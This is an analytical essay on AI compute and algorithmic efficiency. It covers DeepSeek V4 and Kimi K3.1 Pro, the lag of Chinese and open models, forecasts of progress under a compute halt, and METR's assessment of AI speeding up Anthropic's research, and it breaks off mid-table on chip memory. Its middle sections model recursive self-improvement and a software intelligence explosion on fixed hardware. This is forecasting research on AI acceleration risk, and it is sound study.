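| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU-Pro, hard exam questions | 65.5% | 68.3% | 73.5% |
| MATH, competition problems | 60.5% | 57.4% | 64.5% |
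| SimpleQA Verified, factual questions | 28.3% | 30.1% | 55.2% |

Flash is about as good as V3.2, with a quarter less pretraining compute and about a third of the active parameters. The saving in training compute is modest for the 16 months since V3, but it probably understates DeepSeek's progress, because DeepSeek trained a small model on a great deal of text. This reduces the compute needed to run the model, but uses more training compute than necessary to reach a given level of performance.

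Pro and Flash share nearly all their methods, so comparing them gives some idea of what scale adds. Pro used 3.9 times as much pretraining compute as Flash and has 5.6 times as many parameters. It scores 25 points higher than Flash on factual questions, while Flash's newer methods and data raised its score on those questions by less than 2 points over V3.2's. On competition mathematics, Pro scores only 7 points higher than Flash.

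Even Pro used little training compute by American standards. Its pretraining took about a quarter as much as Llama 3.1 405B's, and about a tenth of the low estimate for GPT-4.5.

DeepSeek's largest savings are on long texts. V3 had already compressed the data that attention stores for each token, and V4 also merges the data of neighbouring tokens. In about half of its layers, V4-Pro combines the data for every 4 tokens into one entry, so a text of a million tokens leaves about 250,000 entries, and the model uses only the 1,024 that seem most relevant. In the other layers it combines the data for every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800 entries, and uses them all. The model also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

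With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much calculation per new token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much memory for the stored data. Flash needs 10 percent as much calculation and 7 percent as much memory. On short texts, however, Pro needs about a third more calculation per token than V3.2, because it has more active parameters and attention takes up little of the total. DeepSeek says the savings make it practical for models to reason at greater length, which would use up some of the compute saved.

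DeepSeek continued in this direction in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, compared with 13 billion for both in V4-Flash. The new model therefore needs less computation to read text, but it needs more memory because its total size rose from 284 billion parameters to 748 billion.

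DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by about 3 to 6 months. V4-Pro, reasoning at maximum length, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. ChinaTalk's writers felt the gap was larger.

### Nvidia or Huawei?

Accounts conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, which ChinaTalk translates, attributed the model's delay partly to moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend. ChinaTalk itself concludes that DeepSeek still trained it on Nvidia chips.

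*DeepSeek-V4* reports that overlapping communication with calculation made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives without the overlap, in tests on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. This shows that Huawei's chips can run an important part of the model, but not that they trained it. The paper names no chip in its account of pretraining. It says that DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's standard software for matrix multiplication with its own so that training and inference would give identical results. That would make little sense unless Nvidia chips did at least some of the training, so ChinaTalk's conclusion is probably right.

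36Kr also reported that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025. An unnamed insider said the company was adapting to different chips at the time and was divided over the direction of training. ChinaTalk infers that the effort to use Chinese chips probably caused the failure and delayed V4 by months. If so, DeepSeek lost research time as well as compute because of the chip shortage.

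The evidence for this is thin. In its technical report, DeepSeek describes sudden jumps in the loss during training, but traces them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. It fixed the problem by limiting those values and by choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. DeepSeek doesn't connect the instability to Huawei's chips or to a failed run.

The shortage is easier to see in V4's use. DeepSeek said in its announcement that "constraints on high-end compute" limited how many requests V4-Pro could serve, and that it expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume later in the year. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and equates this to one week of American production after adjusting for quality. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in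 Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The strongest case for efficiency comes from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to download on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its largest training run, scored 53. No open model had come so close to the frontier on this index.

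Moonshot hasn't published a FLOP figure for K3.1 Pro, but according to its Kimi blog, the model is the earlier Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", which went into reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, this raised the score from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. Moonshot also made its training software more efficient, but the improvement came partly from the extra compute. K3.1 Pro is therefore good evidence that a Chinese laboratory can compete with less hardware than its American rivals, but weak evidence that it can keep making progress without more hardware.

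The lead of the best closed models (those without downloadable weights) also grew quickly from 3 points. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind them, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Part of the increase may come from changes that Artificial Analysis makes to the tests in this index from time to time.

### How far behind?

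Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. He takes an open model's score on a second Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before Moonshot released the weights. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The method leaves out models that companies keep private, so the real lead may be longer.

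Other tests show larger gaps. In October, before the weights of K3.1 Pro were available, Barry examined cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier model from Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

| Measure | What trails | Gap |
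|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best open models | 4 months on average |
| General ability, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | Chinese models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | 6 to 7 months |
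| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | 4 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Open models | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Open models | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that open models' scores exaggerate their general ability. Three months is therefore the most favourable figure for K3.1 Pro, and the gap in ordinary work may be longer. The gap also shows no clear trend over time. AISI's estimate of the cybersecurity gap has fallen from an earlier range of 6 to 10 months, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap in general ability of 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026.

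Amazon's Ergo is a useful comparison because export controls don't restrict Amazon's chip purchases. Its best open model still trails K3.1 Pro by about three months. Plentiful chips therefore aren't enough to reach the frontier, and a good team with fewer chips can beat a company with more. However, Amazon may not have tried as hard as Moonshot to build the best model.

### Borrowing from a stronger model

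Distillation could partly explain how laboratories short of chips keep up. Suppose a model solves a hard problem only once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning would need about 10 million tokens to find one correct solution to learn from. A stronger model that reliably solves the problem can supply a solution in 10,000 tokens. At K3.1 Pro's output price of $10 per million tokens, the cost falls from $100 to 10 cents.

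This saving is possible only if a stronger model already exists, as is true of any help V3 got from OpenAI's answers, so a developer at the frontier has to do the search itself. The commentary site Gradient Flow argues that relying on distillation therefore limits how capable a Chinese model can become.

Distillation within one company has the same limit. To build V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. It then had a single model write its own answers and adjusted that model's probabilities for each next token towards those of the specialists. This combined their skills in one model, but DeepSeek had to train the specialists first.

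It is hard to say how much Chinese laboratories owe to American models. The columnist She Zongming, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), reports Moonshot's statement that K3 improved mainly through original changes to its design, not by copying other models. He considers K3.1 Pro a counterexample to the claim that Chinese progress depends on distillation, because it was released after Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences against it. But K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so it would have kept anything K3 had learned through distillation before then. The defences may also not have stopped all distillation.

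### How quickly catch-up gets cheaper

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), Aaron Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with Artificial Analysis scores for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several score levels, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The slope of the line gives the yearly reduction in compute.

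Scher's weighted average of these slopes was 1.76 factors of ten a year:

10^1.76 ≈ 58-fold a year, which he rounds to 60

The median slope gives 16-fold. His own forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5 72B, scored higher with around a tenth of the training compute. At a constant rate, this would be a 40-fold saving in a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and takes more compute to run, which Scher's method does not count.

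The method is also sensitive to models that use compute inefficiently. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one score level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. The estimate for that level was therefore about 30,000-fold a year, even though training had not become that much more efficient in a week. The estimate at another level was only 2-fold. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure.

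Several other choices probably push the estimate up. Developers of newer models can train for the tests in the index, some of which didn't exist when the older models came out. Scher also included distilled models without counting the compute used to train their teacher models. This is reasonable for measuring catch-up, but not for predicting progress at the frontier.

### What a few months' lag is worth

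One reading of this evidence is that efficiency has nearly closed the gap between Chinese and American models. China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, yet its best model was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights. Another reading is that the gap persists because compute is still scarce. Epoch AI notes that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* finds no evidence in V4 that Chinese companies are catching up, and suggests that the gap may be widening.

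The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a short lag is what we should expect even if compute matters a lot. Suppose a laboratory has 1/R of the leader's training compute, and the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of s each year. If the laboratory's own compute stays constant, it can match the leader's current model after

ln R / ln s years

With R = 7.2 (72 percent divided by 10 percent), the wait is about 8.5 months at Scher's median rate of 16-fold a year and 6 months at 60-fold. If the laboratory's own compute also triples every year, the wait falls to between 4.5 and 6 months, which is close to the gaps in the table.

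This check is rough because national shares of compute are a poor measure of what individual laboratories have. Some of the efficient models behind Scher's rates are also Chinese, so the match isn't independent evidence. Still, the check shows that a lag of a few months is compatible with a severe shortage of compute. K3.1 Pro did better than the calculation predicts, possibly because of better methods, distillation, unreported chips or scores that overstate open models' abilities, but nobody has separated these explanations.

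The calculation also depends on the leader having trained its model first. If American laboratories stopped advancing, Chinese ones could probably match them within a year, but would not necessarily move ahead at the same speed. Chinese laboratories would also need chips for inference, and DeepSeek already had too few to serve V4-Pro at full capacity. DeepSeek still wants more hardware despite its efficiency gains. 36Kr reports that it sought outside investment in April 2026 partly to train larger models.

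## 2025 to 2026: forecasts of progress without more compute

Even the laboratories short of chips kept adding some, so nobody has observed what happens to AI progress when compute stops growing. Forecasters have to calculate it. Take a thousandfold rise in effective compute as the target, and suppose that each year spending rises 2.5-fold, price-performance 1.35-fold and efficiency threefold. The wait is

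years = ln 1,000 / ln(2.5 × 1.35 × 3) = 6.91 / (0.92 + 0.30 + 1.10) ≈ 3.0

If a factor stops growing, its logarithm drops out of the sum.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Logarithm | Years to 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, price-performance and efficiency | 10.1× | 2.32 | 3.0 |
| Spending and efficiency; chips stop improving | 7.5× | 2.01 | 3.4 |
| Efficiency alone | 3× | 1.10 | 6.3 |
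| Efficiency alone, at a slower rate | 1.57× | 0.45 | 15 |

The slower rate comes from the September 2026 experiment on small models.

Better chips account for only 13 percent of the total growth on a logarithmic scale, so a halt in chip improvement delays the target by about five months. It also means spending has to grow 23-fold instead of 15-fold. Because the chips don't improve, the developer also needs roughly 23 times as much electricity.

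The rates are illustrative, and like the earlier projections, the example assumes that efficiency would keep tripling every year after compute stopped growing. That is doubtful because some efficiency gains depend on scale, and finding new ones requires experiments, which use compute.

### When compute slows, research slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that better methods come entirely from experiments, which take compute. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on efficiency A multiplied by training compute C:

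Y = F(A × C)

The speed at which efficiency improves depends on E, the compute used for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger β means improvements become harder to find at a faster rate, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Efficiency and training compute then both depend on how fast the developer adds compute. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

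This result holds only if the time horizon rises as a power of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in compute but share nearly all their methods. Ten times the compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared. The largest models fell slightly below the line. The check is fairly weak because it covers only two families and the researchers inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

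They then applied the model to OpenAI. The company's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, imply that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On this path, AI agents would first be able to do one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

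There are hints in the results from the largest models that the time horizon responds less to compute at larger scales. If this is right, the delays will be longer. In a version of the forecast that allows for it, AI reaches one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability seven years later, instead of two.

A complete halt in compute growth would be much worse, because with E fixed, every improvement makes the next one harder to find and nothing compensates. If efficiency starts out growing at the threefold yearly rate, I calculate from the second equation that a thousandfold gain would take about 56 years with β at 0.5 and about 900 years with β at 1. These are not predictions by Whitfill and colleagues, whose forecast doesn't require a value for β, but they show how much the 6.3-year figure depends on efficiency gains continuing by themselves.

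The model's main weakness is that it leaves out researchers, both human and AI. With human staff added, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Leaving out AI researchers could matter far more. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes AI cannot accelerate research without more compute.

In the trend they extended, the time horizon doubled every seven months, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, agents would go from 27-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) in under ten months, although the 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set of tasks.

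In the model, the time horizon can grow nearly twice as fast only if compute does too. If compute hasn't grown that fast, something outside the model is speeding up progress. One candidate is reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Another candidate is that AI has started to do AI research.

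### Automated research on fixed hardware

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical scenario in which AI progress accelerates without new chips. It would begin with AI systems that could do all the work of human AI researchers. These systems would improve the software so that the same chips could run more of them, and they would then improve the software further. Progress would accelerate if each round took less time than the last.

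Full automation isn't enough to cause one, because ideas also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic model to describe the balance. If R is research effort, efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^φ × R^λ

Here φ is the same as 1 − β in the time-horizon model. The returns to research are

r = λ / (1 − φ)

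Under steady growth, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. When AI does the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. So if r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the last, and progress slows down.

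The table shows how sharp the threshold is, assuming that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and that parallel research involves no duplicated work (λ = 1). Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 19% longer | 25 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 10 years |
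| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | 6.3 years |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 3.3 years |

The best estimates of r are close to 1, so it isn't yet clear which side of that threshold AI research is on. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI. Whitfill and Wu report that earlier studies found that r could be above 1, but that the evidence was mixed across different kinds of software.

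The calculation also accounts for the number of AI researchers but not for improvements in their ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: more AI research from each unit of compute, and fewer tasks that only humans can do. The second effect could keep research accelerating even if extra copies of today's AI added little. But the paper deliberately omits shortages of compute for training and experiments from its model, and these shortages are the main objection to a software intelligence explosion.

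### Do more researchers need more chips?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. A laboratory with a million AI systems doing research but no extra chips might have a million ideas waiting to be tested on the same hardware. Testing on small models would save compute, but the results may not hold for larger ones. Newer training methods that gave small models a large speed-up gave larger models very little. The AI systems would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments.

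How much limited compute would slow AI progress depends on whether researchers can substitute for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce compute with more thought, such as by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute eventually achieves almost nothing.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they could see how strongly companies shifted towards compute. They got two opposite answers:

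- **If research depends on the total amount of compute,** σ is 2.58, and researchers can easily substitute for chips. An explosion is then possible if r is above 1.
- **If research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models,** σ is about zero, and researchers can't substitute for chips at all. An explosion then requires φ above 1, which would mean that progress accelerates even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

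I don't put much weight on either number. There are only 27 observations, and the researchers had no direct data on research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the second estimate depends almost entirely on changes in headcount. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The one-third ratio also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that final training runs used only a small part of OpenAI's research compute.

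In the middle case, σ = 1, extra researchers always help, but only in proportion to labour's weight in research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker cite a weight of about 0.67 for OpenAI. Multiplying this by the 0.95 estimate of r gives 0.64, well below the threshold. So even a moderate need for experiments could prevent an explosion that looked possible from r alone.

### How much compute past discoveries took

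Past discoveries give some evidence of how much compute research needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s.

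The experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in 11 hours at peak speed. A quarter of the innovations took almost no calculation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, which splits the memory needed for training across chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

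Among innovations that required significant compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will take hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A small laboratory would struggle to afford that, but OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, enough for hundreds of such projects at once. If compute stopped growing, the largest developers could still run a great many experiments.

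However, Barnett counts only published experiments. Failed attempts could have used much more compute, as could later work to confirm that a method still helped in large models. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. The catalogue also omits post-training and the secret methods of closed laboratories.

Barnett's analysis also gives every innovation equal weight, although in Gundlach and colleagues' account two changes produced most of the historical gain. One of them, the Transformer, came from experiments that used little compute, but much of its benefit depended on later, far larger training runs. Barnett's evidence is therefore stronger on whether discovery can continue on limited hardware than on how much progress the discoveries would bring.

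### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI is already close to sustaining its own acceleration. The team includes Whitfill, Wu and the economist Phil Trammell. Their condition, with compute held fixed, is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

returns to research × boost to research from better AI × improvement in AI from greater efficiency > 1

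They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For the returns to research they use 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Past models suggest that the score rises by about 6.5 points for every unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute, so a tripling adds about 7 points. The remaining quantity has to exceed

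1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent. This means that when efficiency triples, the resulting AI has to be good enough to triple research effort.

The actual boost seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic employees have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

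The 15 percent threshold depends on the disputed rate of efficiency gains, so this comparison is less reassuring than it looks. In the table, research effort triples each year and only the rate of efficiency gains varies.

| Efficiency gain per year | Returns to research | Boost needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 0.41 | 37% |
| 3× | 1 | 15% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

A 9 percent boost would already be enough at Epoch AI's tenfold estimate, but far too small at the slowest rate. The 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the boost has been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

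Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay there, because AI may speed up only some parts of research. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute in training, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. Total compute falls by only about half, because the other process hasn't changed. Progress would then come in a spurt and stall until AI could improve the second process too.

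AI may also improve fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate on these tasks before it accelerates more broadly. This could make training much more efficient without providing the continual learning or judgement that AGI may require.

If the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration on fixed hardware, reinvested revenue could make it strong enough. Better AI brings in revenue, which developers spend on chips that help make better AI. However, this would increase demand for hardware.

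### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside look at AI's effect on a leading developer's research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

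The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This might mean Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

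METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This does not rule out extra compute for experiments as a cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the difference is important. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, so that their extra ideas don't go to waste. Tadepalli uses a model in which

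software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour tenfold and the company also multiplies research compute tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast, but labour accounts for only 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI explains less than half of the acceleration.

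A company with fixed hardware couldn't have bought the extra compute, so Tadepalli's accounting is more useful here than one that gives AI all the credit because AI made that compute worth buying. The accounting depends on how quickly Anthropic expanded its research compute, which Tadepalli infers partly from the company's incentives.

Outsiders can't easily check these forecasts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but the redactions cover METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has started to publish figures on how it allocates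 its compute, which could eventually help settle the question.

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of progress takes about 10 times as much labour. Efficiency is only one part of effective compute, so it has to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Efficiency gains depend on experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Cotra allows for a speed-up of 2 to 3, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, and raises the figure to about 10 because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic employees informally report a 12-fold boost.

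That agreement is encouraging for her model, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them. She also calculates that a shortage of experiments limits the benefit of automation, so that ten times the labour makes software progress only about three times as fast.

In the example at the start of this section, doubling the overall pace adds another 2.32 to the yearly logarithm. The table applies METR's finding to a developer with no new compute by assuming that some share of this addition comes from AI labour and would continue on fixed hardware.

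| Share that continues without more compute | Efficiency gain per year | Years to 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 6.3 |
| 44% (after Tadepalli) | 8.3× | 3.3 |
| 80% (METR's estimate of AI's share) | 19× | 2.3 |

If METR is right about AI's share and none of that share depends on extra compute, efficiency alone could now raise effective compute faster than all three factors did before. With METR's lower acceleration figure of 1.4, the last row would be 3.8 years instead of 2.3.

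I think progress would take longer than these times if compute growth really stopped. The times are based on the original threefold gain, which human researchers also achieved with growing compute. They also assume the faster rate stays constant, but Cotra points out that AI's boost to labour would have to keep growing just to maintain that rate. Anthropic was adding compute throughout METR's study, so the study can't show whether the boost would grow fast enough without new chips.

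## 2025 to 2026: what newer chips added and what chipmakers earned

In the last section's forecasts, better chips account for only 13 percent of the growth in effective compute because the forecasts are based on compute per dollar. Their share is larger by other measures, especially for running AI agents.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 led a surge, the rate was about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

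Sales of compute can grow because buyers get more chips or because each chip does more. The largest AI supercomputers, whose performance has also grown 2.5-fold a year, give a rough idea of the split. The newsletter Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* reports that the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI found that their cost grew 1.9-fold a year, doubling every 13 months, and that their power use about doubled each year. Dividing 2.5 by each of these rates gives the contribution of better chips. The last column compares logarithms.

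| What buyers added | Growth per year | Left for better chips | Better chips' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.6× | 1.56× per chip | 49% |
| Money | 1.9× | 1.3× per dollar | 30% |
| Electricity | 2× | 1.25× per watt | 24% |

The shares differ because a new chip costs more and uses more electricity than the one it replaces. A developer with plenty of money and electricity can therefore get most of the same growth by buying more chips.

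Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second. The combined compute of the chips shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The average chip was therefore about 1.2 times as fast as a quarter earlier, and the increase in the number of chips accounts for about 70 percent of the doubling.

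For AI agents, the quality of the chips matters more. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The extra factor of about 1.8 came largely from newer chips, which run agents better than one would expect from their peak speed. If better chips also produced half of the growth in compute, as they did in the supercomputers, they account for about two thirds of the growth in agent capacity. Epoch AI expects that growth to slow.

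### How a new generation gains

The table compares three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The Blackwell figures are for each AI chip in a GB200 system.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Blackwell (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 2,500 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 186 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Links to neighbouring chips (GB/s) | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |
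| Maximum power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 |

Newer chips can compute at lower precision. The H100 added the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek used to speed up V3's training, and Blackwell added 4-bit. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so there is little room to halve precision again. Epoch AI also found that past formats took three to four years to come into wide use, so the benefit takes time to arrive.

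**Memory bandwidth** is the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. The H100 does arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but has only 1.7 times the bandwidth, so it spends more of its time waiting for data. With Blackwell, the gap roughly stopped widening. To increase bandwidth further, manufacturers have to put memory right beside the processor, whose edges have room for a limited number of connections.

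A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split it across several chips, which exchange results many times for every token. Because fast electrical links work only over short distances, manufacturers pack dozens of chips into one cabinet. This concentrates the heat and makes liquid cooling necessary.

From the A100 to Blackwell, peak speed rose eightfold but maximum power rose threefold, so each watt delivered only about 2.7 times as much calculation. Smaller transistors use less energy, but each reduction in size now saves less than it once did.

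Manufacturers have also made chips faster by making them bigger. A chipmaking machine can print an area of only about 8.6 square centimetres at a time, and Blackwell already joins two pieces of nearly that size. Further growth depends on advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into one unit. Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) reports new deals with Amkor and SPIL for more packaging capacity.

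### Why agents need memory more than arithmetic

During training, a chip processes many tokens at once, so it can use each parameter many times per read. Arithmetic speed and links between chips therefore matter most. When generating text, a chip has to read the model's parameters again for every new token, so memory matters more.

A hypothetical dense model with 40 billion one-byte parameters takes up 40 gigabytes. To write one token for one user, an H100 has to read all 40 gigabytes, which takes about 12 milliseconds. The calculation takes 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or 0.04 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit speed. Serving several users at once helps, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. But each user also needs separate memory for the keys and values of their text.

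AI agents make this worse because they work through very long texts. With compression as good as DeepSeek-V3's, a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes. The table shows how many agents, each with a text this long, one chip could serve if memory were the only limit and the chip reached its full bandwidth.

| | H100 | Blackwell | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
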